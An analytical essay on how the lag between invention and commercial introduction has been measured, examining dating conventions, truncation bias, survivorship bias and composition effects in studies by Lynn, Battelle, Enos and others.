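The panel acknowledged that it had little evidence. Neither the United States nor most other industrial nations collected regular figures on how fast particular technologies spread. Research spending measures effort, not results. The usual estimate of technology's share in productivity growth is what remains after accounting for capital and labour, which the panel called "a measure of ignorance". The panel cited patent counts and a 1986 study by the economist Martin Baily, who thought that innovation in chemicals and several other industries might have slowed over the previous decade. It also cited Mansfield's 1966 work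 on diffusion, which was as old as Lynn's.

The panel also suggested why people might feel that change had sped up when it had not. Foreign companies had become important sources of new technology and often adopted it first. American workers could therefore lose jobs to new technology more often and more suddenly, even if the worldwide pace of innovation stayed the same.

The other studies all measured intervals, but over different stretches and different years:

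| Figures | Counted from | Counted to | Period covered | Mean, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynn | Basic discovery and proof of feasibility | Commercial introduction | 1885–1964 | 37, falling to 14 |
| Battelle | First conception | First realisation | Realised 1933–66 | 18.2 |
| Gellman, US manufacturing | Conception or proof of feasibility | Commercial introduction | Introduced 1953–73 | 7.3 |
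| Klein, chemicals | Invention | Commercial success | Successful 1909–53 | 10.1 |
| Klein, Monsanto | First conception | Commercial success | Successful 1955–73 | 12 |

Battelle's study is the closest to Lynn's in method, since both used detailed histories of a few major innovations and often started the count before a working model existed. Battelle's eight cases from 1947 onwards average 17.4 years, against 14 in Lynn's post-war row. With samples this small, the two figures are broadly consistent.

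Gellman's means cannot extend Lynn's series, because the starting point is usually later and the selection much broader. But they are comparable with one another, and they show that the interval in American manufacturing barely changed over the two decades after 1953. If the fall in Lynn's series was real, it had largely stopped by then, at least for innovations of this kind.

Only Klein's chemicals date back to the early decades in which Lynn found the longest lags. The eleven that succeeded before 1940 took an average of 8.5 years, and the slowest, synthetic detergents, took 17. Lynn's averages for the same decades were 37 and 24 years. Some of the difference must come from Lynn's earlier starting dates. Chemicals may also have taken less time to commercialize than airplanes and televisions.

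## Choosing the start and end dates

Measuring a lag requires choosing a start date and an end date. James Bright, whose proposition about long lags Klein defended, divided innovation into eight stages, which make these choices easier to see. Klein listed all eight, and the right-hand column below shows where the lag starts and ends in the studies discussed so far.

| Stage | What happens | Who starts or stops here |
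|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientific discovery or observation, or recognition of a need | Lynn starts, in some cases |
| 2 | Theory or design concept | Battelle's study and Klein start; possibly Gellman |
| 3 | Laboratory experiment confirms the principle | – |
| 4 | Laboratory model does what the product is meant to do | The innovation lag starts; possibly Gellman |
| 5 | Field trial or full-scale trial | – |
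| 6 | Commercial introduction | The innovation lag stops; Lynn, Gellman and Enos stop |
| 7 | Widespread adoption, beginning when a year's profits cover that year's expenses | Klein stops |
| 8 | Proliferation into other devices and uses | – |

Strictly defined, the innovation lag runs from the fourth stage to the sixth, but Lynn's starting points range across the first four. The end date is also hard to fix. Bright admitted that the line between a field trial and a commercial introduction is often unclear and "may be shifted simply by intent". For example, a company that charges a customer for a trial machine has arguably made a sale.

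Klein thought eight years was a very conservative estimate of the whole process because it had eight stages. That does not follow, since a stage can take days. A table of lags in the textbook chapter *How Is Science Done?* lists medical X-rays at one month, from December 1895 to January 1896.

Bright later used a shorter list in a chapter for *Technological Innovation* by Kelly, Kranzberg and colleagues (1975). The list separates the first sale from wide adoption. A lag measured to break-even combines the time needed to develop a product with the time needed to win customers.

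### The xerographic copier

Xerography, Chester Carlson's copying process, uses dry powder instead of ink. According to ASME's *#88 Xerography*, Carlson first dusted powder over an exposed plate and transferred the imprint to paper in 1938. The Haloid Company, later Xerox, publicly demonstrated the process in 1948 and introduced a machine called the Model A in 1949. In 1955 it introduced a fully automatic machine that made enlarged prints from microfilm. The 914, which Invention & Technology describes as the first fast, low-cost and convenient office copier, followed in 1959.

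Published lags for this one innovation range from 13 years to about 25:

| Dating | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enos | 1937 | 1950 | 13 |
| *How Is Science Done?* | 1935 | 1950 | 15 |
| Bright, to break-even | 1934 | 1955–57 | 21–23 |
| Battelle's study | 1937 | 1959 | 22 |
| Bright, to office copying | 1934 | about 1960 | about 25 |

All five start before Carlson had made a copy, and a 1937 start date can only mark an idea or a patent application. Mort, in *Xerography*, dated the invention to 1938. Counting from 1938 to the Model A gives a lag of 11 years, shorter than any figure in the table.

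The start dates differ by only three years, so most of the disagreement comes from the end dates, which are up to ten years apart because the compilers had different products in mind. Customers used the Model A to make lithographic printing plates, and Battelle (2010) notes that cheap, convenient copiers took more than a decade longer to reach offices. A compiler interested in xerography as a process will choose 1949 or 1950 as the end date, while one interested in the office copier will choose 1959. On Bright's list, the 914 could be the sixth stage of the copier or the eighth stage of xerography.

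More research would not settle which date to use. Battelle's scientists had developed Carlson's process under contract, so Battelle almost certainly knew about the earlier machine when it chose 1959 for its 1973 study.

### Penicillin, nylon and cellophane

The length of the lag depends on whether the innovation is a single drug or a whole class of drugs. Klein's table gives 16 years for penicillin, from 1928 to 1944. The textbook table has no row for penicillin but gives 30 years for "antibiotics", from 1910 to 1940. Streptomycin, another antibiotic, took five years according to both Klein and Enos.

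Klein's start date for penicillin is also very early. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould killed bacteria in a dish, an observation that belongs to Bright's first stage. Howard Florey's group at Oxford first cured infected mice with penicillin in 1940. Klein's end date is four years after that experiment.

The tables list almost the same lag for nylon. Klein and Enos both have 11 years, from 1928 to 1939, and the textbook has 12. But 1928 is when the chemist Wallace Carothers joined Du Pont. He did not make nylon until 1935, so the 11 years include seven of research before nylon existed. Compilers can agree on a date because they share a convention or a source, even if the date does not mark an invention.

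Agreement on the length of a lag can be even more misleading. The textbook and Klein's table both give cellophane a lag of 12 years, but the textbook puts its invention in 1900 and its introduction in 1912, while Klein's table puts them in 1912 and 1924.

### How dating can create a trend

If compilers disagreed at random about dates, their errors would make a trend harder to see but would not create one. They could create a false trend if they dated early and late cases differently.

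Five products appear in both the textbook's table and Enos's: nylon, radar, the self-winding watch, xerography and the zipper. Their lags average 21 years in the textbook and 14 in Enos. If early cases came from a source like the textbook and late cases from a source like Enos, lags would seem to fall by a third even if they hadn't changed.

The same thing can happen within a single table. Enos dates the fluorescent lamp from 1859, crediting the physicist Edmond Becquerel, and the gyro-compass from 1852, crediting Léon Foucault, who had built a gyroscope to demonstrate the Earth's rotation. But the long-playing record starts in 1945, three years before Columbia sold it. In the earlier comparison by invention date, the mean lag of Enos's products fell by 16 years. Without the lamp and the gyro-compass it falls by only 9, so those two start dates account for nearly half of the apparent shortening.

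Recent technologies also have distant ancestors. Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, pointed out that Einstein worked out the pure science of the laser in 1916, some 45 years before anyone developed the technology. A compiler who dated the laser the way Enos dated the gyro-compass would add those 45 years to its lag. Few are likely to, because a recent product usually comes with a patent, a prototype and a company history, and there seems little need to look further back. Historians have had much longer to search for the ancestors of older products.

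In Enos's study of petroleum refining, the direction of the trend depends on which invention is chosen as the start of the first cracking process. Cracking, which splits heavy oil molecules to make petrol, first succeeded commercially with the Burton process of 1913. Enos gave it two possible inventions, an English patent of 1889 on distilling oil under pressure and the decision by Burton and his assistant around 1910 to apply heat and pressure to one particular fraction of the oil. The lag is 24 years from the first and three from the second. The eight later cracking processes averaged about 11 years, each counted from its earliest listed invention. Lags in the industry therefore seem to have halved after the Burton process if the 1889 date is used, but more than tripled if the 1910 date is used. Enos called the selection of inventions "quite arbitrary".

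Joining figures from different studies carries the same risk. Bright's 1975 chapter cites a 1937 federal report in which the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan found a median of 33 years from conception to commercial success for 19 inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913. Enos's table has seven products introduced in those years, with a median of 8 years. Both medians may be correct, because Gilfillan chose other inventions, started counting earlier and stopped later. Enos's median for products introduced since 1920 is also 8 years, the same as for the earlier period. But a chart that went from Gilfillan's figure to Enos's recent one would show the lag falling by three-quarters.

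End dates can produce the same effect. Rosenberg observed that new technologies usually start out very primitive and become useful through long improvement. People tend to remember the version of an old technology that succeeded, such as the 914, and date its arrival from that. A recent technology may not have a mature version yet, so they have to date its arrival from its first crude product.

An early start date can also capture a real change, but one in the time before the invention. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes a study in which Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to assess whether a wide range of inventions could have been made sooner. Most could not have been; the airplane, for instance, had to wait for an engine with enough power for its weight. In a passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily, Potter reports that the gap between when an invention became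 possible and when it appeared has narrowed over time, in both the mean and the median. If so, a study that starts from distant precursors may correctly find that the total time to commercial introduction fell, even if the innovation lag stayed the same.

### Does an innovation have a start date at all?

Kline and Rosenberg objected more fundamentally that it is "a serious mistake" to treat an innovation as a well-defined thing that enters the economy on a precise date, a view they blamed on the Patent Office and high school history books. This view fits what they called the linear model, in which research leads to development, development to production, and production to marketing.

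Their alternative, the chain-linked model, starts with a design. Work then moves through testing and production to the market, but problems at every step send engineers back to earlier ones, and users' complaints lead to new designs. Engineers can draw on science at any stage. When they have a problem, they first use what they and their colleagues know, then turn to the literature and outside experts, and commission research only if all of that fails. Research may therefore come in the middle of an innovation or not at all. The bicycle did not start from science, and when Kline and Rosenberg wrote, there was still no accepted analysis of how a bicycle with a rider stays upright.

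They had equal doubts about the end date. In an earlier study, Enos had found that the first introduction of four new refining processes cut costs by an average of 1.5 per cent a year, and that later improvements to the same processes cut them by considerably more. Some progress has no date of introduction at all, so it would not appear in a table of lags. For example, generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity took seven pounds of coal in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s, because of a series of small, little-known changes to boilers, turbines and alloys.

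A long lag can also reflect the price of a competing product rather than slow work. Scientists had largely finished the basic research for synthetic rubber before the First World War, but it could not compete with cheap natural rubber between the wars. It became worth producing when the Second World War cut off supplies of natural rubber. Kline and Rosenberg thought that until then synthetic rubber "deserved to be neglected". Its lag reflects the price of natural rubber at least as much as the speed of chemists or companies.

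These arguments are convincing against treating any single lag as a natural fact about an innovation, but they are weaker against comparing lags dated by the same convention. Klein cites the economist John Jewkes, who thought that drawing too sharp a line between invention and development was as foolish as trying to decide whether twilight is night or day, yet insisted that invention and development were fundamentally different. Astronomers end civil twilight when the centre of the sun is six degrees below the horizon. This is a convention, but because it is the same every day, anybody can use it to find out whether evenings are getting longer.

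The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a way of dating adds some number of years to each lag. Then:

change in the recorded average = change in the actual average + change in the average number of years added

If dating adds ten years to early and late cases alike, the last term is zero and the recorded change in years is correct. If it adds ten years only to early cases, the recorded change includes a ten-year fall that did not happen. Even a constant error distorts the percentage change. With ten years added throughout, a real fall from 10 years to 5 is recorded as a fall from 20 to 15, which is a quarter instead of a half.

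### A single rule

A rule based on the definitions of invention and commercial introduction could run as follows:

1. Before looking up any dates, define the product by what it does for the buyer.
2. Start in the year when something first did that job in a working demonstration, even badly. Theories, natural effects and patents without a working model do not count.
3. Stop in the year of the first sale or first commercial use of something that does that job, however crude it is. Announcements and break-even do not count.
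4. If the evidence leaves two possible years, keep both and calculate the trend each way.

Under this rule, xerography took 11 years if the product is a machine that reproduces images by the dry process. Nylon and penicillin took about four years each if the end dates in the tables are right. The gyro-compass's lag would start with the first gyroscope that could find north for a ship, decades after Foucault. The fluorescent lamp is harder to date, but Becquerel's tubes did glow, so the rule might keep its lag at 79 years, leaving one very long early lag in the data.

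Another rule is to date an invention from its first practical version. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, argues for this definition and considers anything earlier only a demo or prototype. The rule is reasonable for crediting Edison with the light bulb, but it is poor for measuring lags because a practical version is by definition nearly ready for sale, so much of the time between a prototype and a product is left out.

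A single rule also requires evidence of similar quality from every period. An industrial laboratory of the 1930s kept dated notebooks, while a mechanic of the 1890s may have left only a patent, filed after the first model worked. The rule would then date the early inventions too late and make their lags too short, which could hide a real decline in the lag.

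## Correcting for lags that had not ended

Even if a researcher dates every invention by the same rule, a table of lags leaves out inventions that nobody has sold yet. A sample drawn in 1965 can include an invention of 1945 only if its lag was 20 years or less, so the average lag for recent inventions looks shorter than it is.

Statisticians call this right truncation. In right censoring, by contrast, the researcher knows about the unfinished case and records its lag so far as a minimum. Epidemiologists have worked on both problems because they face them at the start of every outbreak. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, describe a sample of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in the sample only if they died in less than 16 days, and someone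 whose symptoms began on 31 March only if they died in less than five. People who fell ill later would therefore seem to die faster even if the disease had not changed.

### How large the distortion can be

The size of the distortion depends on how lags are distributed. The simplest assumption is that an unsold invention has the same chance of reaching the market every year, however long it has waited. Lags then follow the exponential distribution, with many short lags and a long tail. Its standard deviation equals its mean, and its median is about 69 per cent of the mean. The lags for Enos's 35 products come fairly close to this, with a standard deviation a little above the mean and a median of 59 per cent of the mean.

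Call the true mean lag m and the number of years between the invention and the drawing of the sample w, for window. After w years, a share e^(−w/m) of the inventions is still unsold. Waiting does not change an invention's chances, so these have another m years to go on average, and their lags will average w + m. The true mean is the average of the sold and unsold groups, weighted by their shares. Solving for the mean of the sold group, the only one in the table, gives:

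observed mean = m − w / (e^(w/m) − 1)

Suppose the true mean is 25 years throughout and someone draws the sample in 1965:

| Year of invention | Window, in years | Share on the market by 1965 | Their mean lag, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885 | 80 | 96% | 22 |
| 1925 | 40 | 80% | 15 |
| 1945 | 20 | 55% | 9 |

The average seems to fall by more than half, although nothing about the inventions has changed. When the window is much shorter than the typical lag, the observed mean is close to half the window. On these assumptions, the inventions of 1945 could not average more than 10 years in a 1965 sample, even if their true mean were 100 years.

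When researchers sort inventions by invention date, truncation always makes recent lags look shorter, so a fall in such a table is weak evidence of a real one. A table with no fall would be more surprising, because it would suggest that lags had grown longer.

### Battelle's nine cases regrouped

The nine innovations in Battelle's 1973 study, with the dates that Klein printed, give opposite impressions depending on how they are sorted. These are the mean lags, in years, of three groups of three:

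| Sorted by | Earliest three | Middle three | Latest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conception | 26 | 18 | 10 |
| Realisation | 20 | 16 | 19 |

Battelle found no evidence that the lag had shortened because it looked at the most recently completed cases, and it could have reported that the lag had fallen by more than half if it had looked at the most recently conceived ones instead.

Truncation accounts for some of that fall. The three latest conceptions date from 1950 and 1951, so a study published in 1973 could not record a lag of more than 23 years for any of them. Two of the six earlier innovations, hybrid corn at 25 years and the heart pacemaker at 32, exceeded that limit. The comparison is fairer without those two, and the other four early cases still average 19 years, almost nine years more than the latest three.

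That gap is based on seven lags. Of the 35 ways to pick three of them, two give a total as low as that of the three with the latest conception dates. If lags were unrelated to dates, a gap at least this wide would therefore appear about 6 per cent of the time. This makes a real shortening somewhat more likely, but it is not strong evidence.

Even this much depends on whether Battelle would have accepted an innovation completed as late as 1973. The last one on its list was completed in 1966. If Battelle wanted a few years of commercial history before including a case, the latest three had only 15 or 16 years in which to be completed. Only one of the six earlier innovations, the organophosphorus insecticides at 13 years, was completed that quickly, and comparing one case with three is worthless. The nine cases can show that Battelle's conclusion depended on the date used to sort them, but they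 are too few to show whether lags fell.

### Sorting by the later date

Sorting by completion removes truncation, since every lag in the table has ended. In *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) call a group sorted by the earlier event a forward cohort and one sorted by the later event a backward cohort. They warn that backward cohorts have their own bias, which depends on whether case numbers are growing or shrinking.

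Suppose that half of all inventions take 5 years to reach the market and half take 35. If the number of inventions per year is constant, the products introduced in 1950 are an even mix of quick inventions from 1945 and slow ones from 1915, with a mean lag of 20 years. If people instead made twice as many inventions in 1945 as in 1915, the products introduced in 1950 include two quick inventions for every slow one, and the mean lag is 15 years, although each invention still has the same chance of being quick or slow. If the number of inventions had fallen between 1915 and 1945, the mean lag would be more than 20 years.

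Britton and Scalia Tomba (2018), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, worked out the general rule for infections. When the number of starting events grows at a rate r, looking backwards from the later event shrinks the weight of a delay of t years in proportion to e^(−rt). Applied to exponential lags with a true mean of m, this gives another exponential distribution with a smaller mean:

observed mean = m / (1 + rm)

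Lynn must have sorted the table's rows by an event later than discovery. The Commission noted that all 20 innovations had entered commercial development by 1950. If the rows went by date of discovery, every innovation in the 1945 to 1964 row would have had an incubation of at most five years, but the mean for that row is nine years.

That leaves two dates by which the innovations could have been sorted, the start of commercial development and the commercial introduction. The first row begins in 1885, the year the earliest development started, which favours sorting by the start of development. The last row runs to 1964, long after the last development started, which fits introductions better. The airplane, television, computer and machine tools would fall into the same rows either way. Both dates come at or after the end of incubation, so the incubation figures describe backward cohorts and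 growth could have distorted them.

The formula shows how much growth it would take. Turned upside down, it reads:

1 / observed mean = 1/m + r

If the true mean stays the same, the rise in the growth rate between two rows equals the difference between the reciprocals of their averages. For a fall in incubation from 30 years to 9, the difference is 1/9 − 1/30, or 0.078. The number of major discoveries would have had to go from no growth to growth of nearly 8 per cent a year, doubling about every nine years. Any growth in the early period would make the required later rate even higher.

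Growth in invention would have to rise a great deal to explain the whole decline, but the first half is easier to explain than the second. The drop from 30 years to 16 requires a rise in growth of only 2.9 percentage points, which is plausible given that US patents were growing by 3.7 per cent a year in the late 1960s. The drop from 16 years to 9 requires a further 4.9 points, just after a depression and a world war. The formula also assumes that growth has been steady for a long time compared with the lags, so a brief burst of invention would not be enough.

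Growth in patents is also doubtful evidence here, because Lynn chose only major discoveries, and patents can multiply without any increase in those. If major discoveries arrived at a steady rate, sorting by the later date did not distort the comparison. Growth could plausibly have exaggerated the fall in incubation between the early and interwar rows, but it is unlikely to have produced the whole decline.

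If Lynn sorted innovations by the start of development, truncation affects the commercial development period, because the rows are forward cohorts for this stage. An innovation whose development began in 1950 had about 15 years to reach the market and be counted, and one from 1945 had about 20. If development times were exponentially distributed with a true mean of 8 years, the interwar figure, the observed means would be 5.3 years for the 1950 start and 6.2 years for the 1945 start. Lynn's post-war figure is 5 years, so truncation could account for most of the drop from 8.

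But development times are probably not exponentially distributed. Hardly any product takes only a few months to develop, and if most take between 4 and 12 years, a 15-year window cuts off very few. It also helped that Lynn left out anything that began development after 1950, because this gave even the latest cases a reasonable time to finish.

### Giving every cohort the same window

The simplest remedy is to count only lags up to some fixed length in every period. With a limit of 20 years, an 1885 invention that took 30 years to reach the market is left out, just as a 1945 invention with the same lag would be missing from a 1965 sample. In the example with a true mean of 25 years, the average lag in each cohort would then be 9 years, and the false trend would disappear.

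Counting only lags of 20 years or less also removes much of any true trend. Suppose lags are exponentially distributed and their true mean fell from 37 years to 14, as in Lynn's totals. The average among lags of 20 years or less would fall only from 9.1 years to 7.7, a change too small to detect in a sample of 20 innovations. Most of the shortening would consist of inventions moving from above the 20-year limit to below it, which would barely change the average among those below it.

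A shortening of the lag would show clearly in the share of inventions that reached the market within 20 years, which would rise from 42 per cent to 76 per cent. But to calculate that share, a researcher also has to know how many inventions had not reached the market. This is the main reason to keep unfinished cases in the sample as censored cases. Charniga and colleagues point out that leaving them out truncates the data and makes delays look too short.

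### A worked example with unfinished cases

Suppose a researcher in 1965 has a list of ten inventions, five from 1940 and five from 1955. Of the 1940 inventions, four reached the market, after 4, 8, 12 and 20 years, and one remains unsold after 25. Of the 1955 inventions, two reached the market, after 4 and 8 years, and three remain unsold after 10. The two groups can be compared only over their first ten years, and in each group two of the five inventions were on sale by then. Averaging only the inventions that reached the market would make the lag appear to have nearly halved, from 11 years for the 1940 group to 6 for the 1955 group.

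The Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method in medical research, combines all ten without guessing when the unsold ones will sell. At each age at which some invention reached the market, the researcher counts the inventions still unsold and under observation just before that age, and works out what fraction of them sold. Multiplying together the fractions that did *not* sell gives the share still unsold:

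| Years after invention | Unsold and under observation | Sold at that age | Share still unsold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 = 80% |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 80% × 6/8 = 60% |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 40% × 1/2 = 20% |

The three unsold inventions of 1955 count in the first two rows and then drop out, because they were observed for only ten years. The share still unsold falls below 50 per cent at year 12, so the estimated median lag is 12 years, compared with 8 years for the six inventions that were sold.

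The last two rows use data only from the 1940 inventions. The method assumes that the unsold inventions of 1955 will reach the market at the same rate as those of 1940 did after the same wait, which anyone who thinks lags shortened would dispute. To test for a trend, the researcher has to draw a separate curve for each cohort and compare them only up to the end of the shorter window. Here both curves show 60 per cent unsold after ten years.

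Inventions that never reach the market cause another difficulty. If there are many of them, the curve levels off well above zero and the mean lag is undefined, though the share introduced within a given number of years can still be calculated. The method also requires a list of inventions chosen without regard to later success. None of the tables of famous innovations discussed so far meets that requirement, since their cases were noticed because they succeeded.

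### Working backwards from finished cases

When the data include only finished cases, a partial correction is still possible. It works backward from the longest lag, using a method that the astronomer Donald Lynden-Bell published in 1971. In Seaman and colleagues' version, the researcher counts, for each observed lag, the cases that had a lag no longer than that and a window at least that long. The fraction of these cases with exactly that lag estimates how common it is among lags of that length or shorter.

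Battelle's nine cases illustrate the correction, with 1973 as the closing date. The longest lag is the pacemaker's 32 years. Six innovations had windows of at least 32 years, and one of the six took that long, so an estimated five-sixths of all lags are shorter. The next longest lag is hybrid corn's 25 years. It was one of the five remaining innovations with windows of at least 25 years, which leaves four-fifths of the five-sixths, or two-thirds. An estimated third of all lags therefore exceed 23 years, although only two of the nine cases do. The other seven lags average 15.3 years and need no further correction, because all nine innovations had windows long enough to include lags of this length.

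The corrected mean lag is 19.7 years, compared with an uncorrected mean of 18.2 for Battelle's cases. It is the sum of one-third of 28.5, the average of the two long lags, and two-thirds of 15.3. If the closing date was really 1966, the same method gives about 23 years.

The calculation assumes that the lag did not change over time, so it cannot test for a trend directly, but it does show how large a false trend to expect. With a closing date of 1973, the average lag should be about 19.7 years for the six early conceptions and 15.3 for the three late ones, a gap of 4.4 years. The actual gap is 11.8 years. Truncation therefore explains a little over a third of it, and the rest is either chance or a real shortening. With enough cases, a researcher could let the distribution of lags vary with the starting date and test for a trend while allowing for truncation. Seaman and colleagues review several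 methods for doing this.

Some samples include only innovations introduced between two dates. Gellman's innovations all entered the market between 1953 and 1973, so an invention from 1940 could be included only if its lag was 13 to 33 years, and one from 1960 only if its lag was 13 years or less. Sorting that sample by invention date would therefore show a large fall in the lag even if lags had not changed. The National Science Board avoided this problem by sorting by introduction date, though growth may distort the results of that method. *Nonparametric Methods for Doubly Truncated Data* describes an estimator that allows for both limits.

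### How far a correction can be trusted

No correction can recover lags longer than the longest window from the sample alone. If some inventions of the 1880s took more than 80 years to reach the market, a sample drawn in 1965 omits them, and the reverse-time method estimates only the distribution of lags up to that limit. To estimate longer lags, a researcher has to assume a mathematical shape for the whole distribution.

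The corrected estimate can depend heavily on the shape assumed for the distribution of lags. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* covers 64 cases of lymphoma in patients who had taken a class of anti-inflammatory drugs. Without correction for truncation, the mean time from treatment to lymphoma is 135 weeks, whether the times are assumed to follow an exponential distribution or the more flexible Weibull. With the correction, the mean is 581 weeks under the exponential and 193 under the Weibull. The margin of error for the corrected exponential estimate runs from 264 weeks to 7,528 weeks (about 145 years).

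Seaman and colleagues had a larger sample, 304 people in Britain who had died of COVID-19 by early April 2020, but their estimates were not much more precise. The average time from first symptoms to death in the sample was 7.1 days. With just one of the distributions they tried, corrected estimates of the mean ranged from 19 to 36 days. Across all their models, the estimated share of eventual deaths that came more than 30 days after first symptoms ranged from 21 to 88 per cent. Most people in the sample had fallen ill less than 20 days before it closed, so the data contained little information about longer delays.

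Historians of technology have the advantage that they can wait for more lags to end. A sample of inventions from 1945 that closed in 1965 had a window of 20 years, but one drawn in 2026 has a window of 81 years, almost the same as inventions from 1885 had in 1965. If the true mean lag is 25 years, truncation would now lower the average for 1945 by only about three years. Inventions from the last decades of the century still have short windows, so truncation is as serious a problem for them as it was for Lynn's generation.

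## Checking which inventions entered the sample

Following a sample for longer allows more of its inventions to reach commercial introduction, but it does not add inventions that were left out. Studying only inventions that succeeded and that historians remembered can distort the results through survivorship bias. Edgerton (2008), in *Invention*, complains that historians have covered "only some of the technologies which were later successful". Most inventions leave much less of a trace. Owners have kept no more than 10 per cent of patents in force for the full term.

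Even a product that reached the market can be missing from the record. The German chemist Walther Nernst invented an electric lamp made of a material that glowed when hot and could be lit with a match. The electrical company AEG bought the rights and made Nernst rich, and General Electric was worried about the lamp around the time it founded its research laboratory. But the lamp sold mostly in very small markets, such as early fax machines. Although it had an innovation lag, Enos's table omits it and includes the fluorescent lamp.

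Survivorship bias creates a false trend only if it selects inventions differently in different periods. Suppose that in every decade half of the inventions that reach the market take 5 years and half take 25, so the true mean lag is always 15 years. If a list includes three slow inventions for every quick one from the 1890s, but three quick ones for every slow one from the 1950s, the mean lag will appear to fall from 20 years to 10.

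A difference in that direction is likely if inventions that are slow to reach the market are also slow to become important, because the recent part of the list will then contain too few of them. *Technological Transformations and Long Waves* (Ayres, 1989) describes a view, associated with the economist Christopher Freeman, that some periods of rapid growth depended on technologies that companies had tentatively introduced much earlier. Someone compiling a list of major innovations in 1965 can include an 1890s invention that took half a century to become important, but cannot yet recognise its counterpart from the 1950s, even if it is already on sale. This differs from truncation because the missing inventions may already have reached the market.

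The choice of inventions can also hide a real shortening of the lag. Historians may leave out an early invention because its long development left few records, and the early part of the list would then be missing long lags.

### Where the lists came from

Many compilers take their cases from earlier books, so one author's choices can affect several later tables. Enos took 23 of the 35 lags from a single collection of case histories, *The Sources of Invention*, first published in 1958 (second edition, Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman, 1969). The collection was meant to show the causes and consequences of industrial innovation, and speed was not its main subject. An essay from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) describes what is almost certainly the same study, covering about sixty inventions from acrylic fibres to the zip fastener. More than half were largely the work of individuals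 without a research institution behind them, often with limited resources.

Enos's other twelve lags came from histories of particular industries and products. One was a history of the radio industry, and another covered the Industrial Revolution. The choice of books turns out to matter a great deal. Leaving out the five eighteenth-century machines, as before, the median lags are:

| Introduced | All 30 products | The 23 from Jewkes and colleagues |
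|---|---|---|
| Before 1920 | 8 years (9 products) | 25 years (5 products) |
| 1920 and later | 8 years (21 products) | 6.5 years (18 products) |

The median lag does not change in the full table, but it falls by almost three-quarters in the cases from Jewkes and colleagues. Most of the difference comes from four early products that Enos found elsewhere: the safety razor, the wireless telegraph, the wireless telephone and the triode vacuum tube. Their lags were all between seven and nine years. Neither selection is wrong, but Enos could include the early radio inventions only because someone had written a history of radio. A history of another industry might have given a different median.

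In *Inventors in the Dictionary of National Biography*, MacLeod and Nuvolari examine how the dictionary's Victorian editors chose British inventors born between 1650 and 1850, and how the Victorian idea of invention influenced later accounts of the Industrial Revolution. A modern researcher who compiles a sample from those accounts partly adopts the Victorians' judgement of which inventors mattered.

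### The dispute over Mensch's list

The most thorough argument about such a list concerned the timing of innovations, not their lags. In 1975 Gerhard Mensch published a list of "basic innovations", the few that create new industries, to support a theory about economic growth. Mensch thought that investors avoid risky long-term ventures while business is good and become more willing to try them when it stagnates. He therefore expected basic innovations to cluster in depressions, such as those of the 1880s and 1930s.

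If Mensch was right, lags should rise and fall instead of steadily shrinking. If a cluster of innovations came in 1935, for example, an invention from 1895 might have a lag of forty years and one from 1925 a lag of only ten. Comparing those two years would then show a steep fall in the lag that had nothing to do with better research or management.

Clark, Freeman and Soete objected in 1981 that Mensch's list could not support the theory. According to Kleinknecht's *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?* (1987), they questioned whether Mensch's source was representative and how he had selected and dated cases from it. Kleinknecht compared the list with other sources and agreed that it had too few innovations from the early years of economic upswings. With those years better covered, Mensch's narrow clusters became broad waves lasting decades. Clark and colleagues later accepted that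 innovations might bunch together, but saw no evidence that depressions triggered them.

The economist Solomos Solomou still thought the dates fitted a random pattern, and pointed out that a simple count treats innovations of very different importance as equal. Kleinknecht tried to reduce the influence of any one compiler by combining Mensch's 133 innovations with lists of 158 by Van Duijn and 170 by Haustein and Neuwirth. An innovation on all three lists counted three times, on the theory that it was the safest case.

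But the lists agreed partly because of copying. The compilers of the other two lists knew Mensch's, and both lists overlapped strongly with it. Van Duijn's list and Haustein and Neuwirth's were compiled independently of each other and overlapped only modestly. So experts working separately often chose different basic innovations for the same period. Kleinknecht found a similar wave pattern after leaving out Mensch's cases, so copying does not explain the waves. *Breaking the waves* later ran a statistical test on a new combined series and found support for only the weakest form of clustering, in which the yearly counts vary more than they would if innovations arrived at random at a steady rate.

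Uneven coverage matters less for average lags than for counts. Leaving out half of the innovations of the 1920s halves the count for that decade, but it changes the average lag only if the missing innovations had unusually short or long lags. The objections to Mensch's list therefore do not show that average lags are wrong. They do show that a compiler's choices can change the historical pattern, and that agreement between two lists is weak evidence unless the compilers worked independently.

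### How far a changing mix could explain Lynn's decline

A fair selection can still mislead if the kinds of innovation in it change. Gellman's figures for American manufacturing showed such a composition effect on a small scale. For Lynn's much larger decline, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress printed averages by market and by source of development money, in years:

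| Group | Incubation | Commercial development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Industrial products | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| Federally funded | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Privately funded | 24 | 7 | 31 |

The differences are all in incubation, the stage that accounts for nearly all of Lynn's decline. Consumer products even took a year longer to develop than industrial ones. A shift towards consumer products or federal funding would therefore produce a large fall in incubation and little change in development, much as in Lynn's table.

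The effect equals the change in a group's share multiplied by the gap between the groups. If every early innovation had been industrial and every post-war one a consumer product, the average lag would have fallen by 34 − 20 = 14 years. A change of market could therefore explain at most 14 years of Lynn's 23-year fall, leaving at least 9 unexplained. A complete switch from private to federal funding could explain at most 31 − 19 = 12 years, leaving at least 11.

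The switch to consumer products was probably incomplete. Lynn's post-war row almost certainly includes the computer and numerically controlled machine tools, which are both industrial products. If the row has six innovations, at most two-thirds were consumer products, and the change of market could explain only about 9 years of the shortening.

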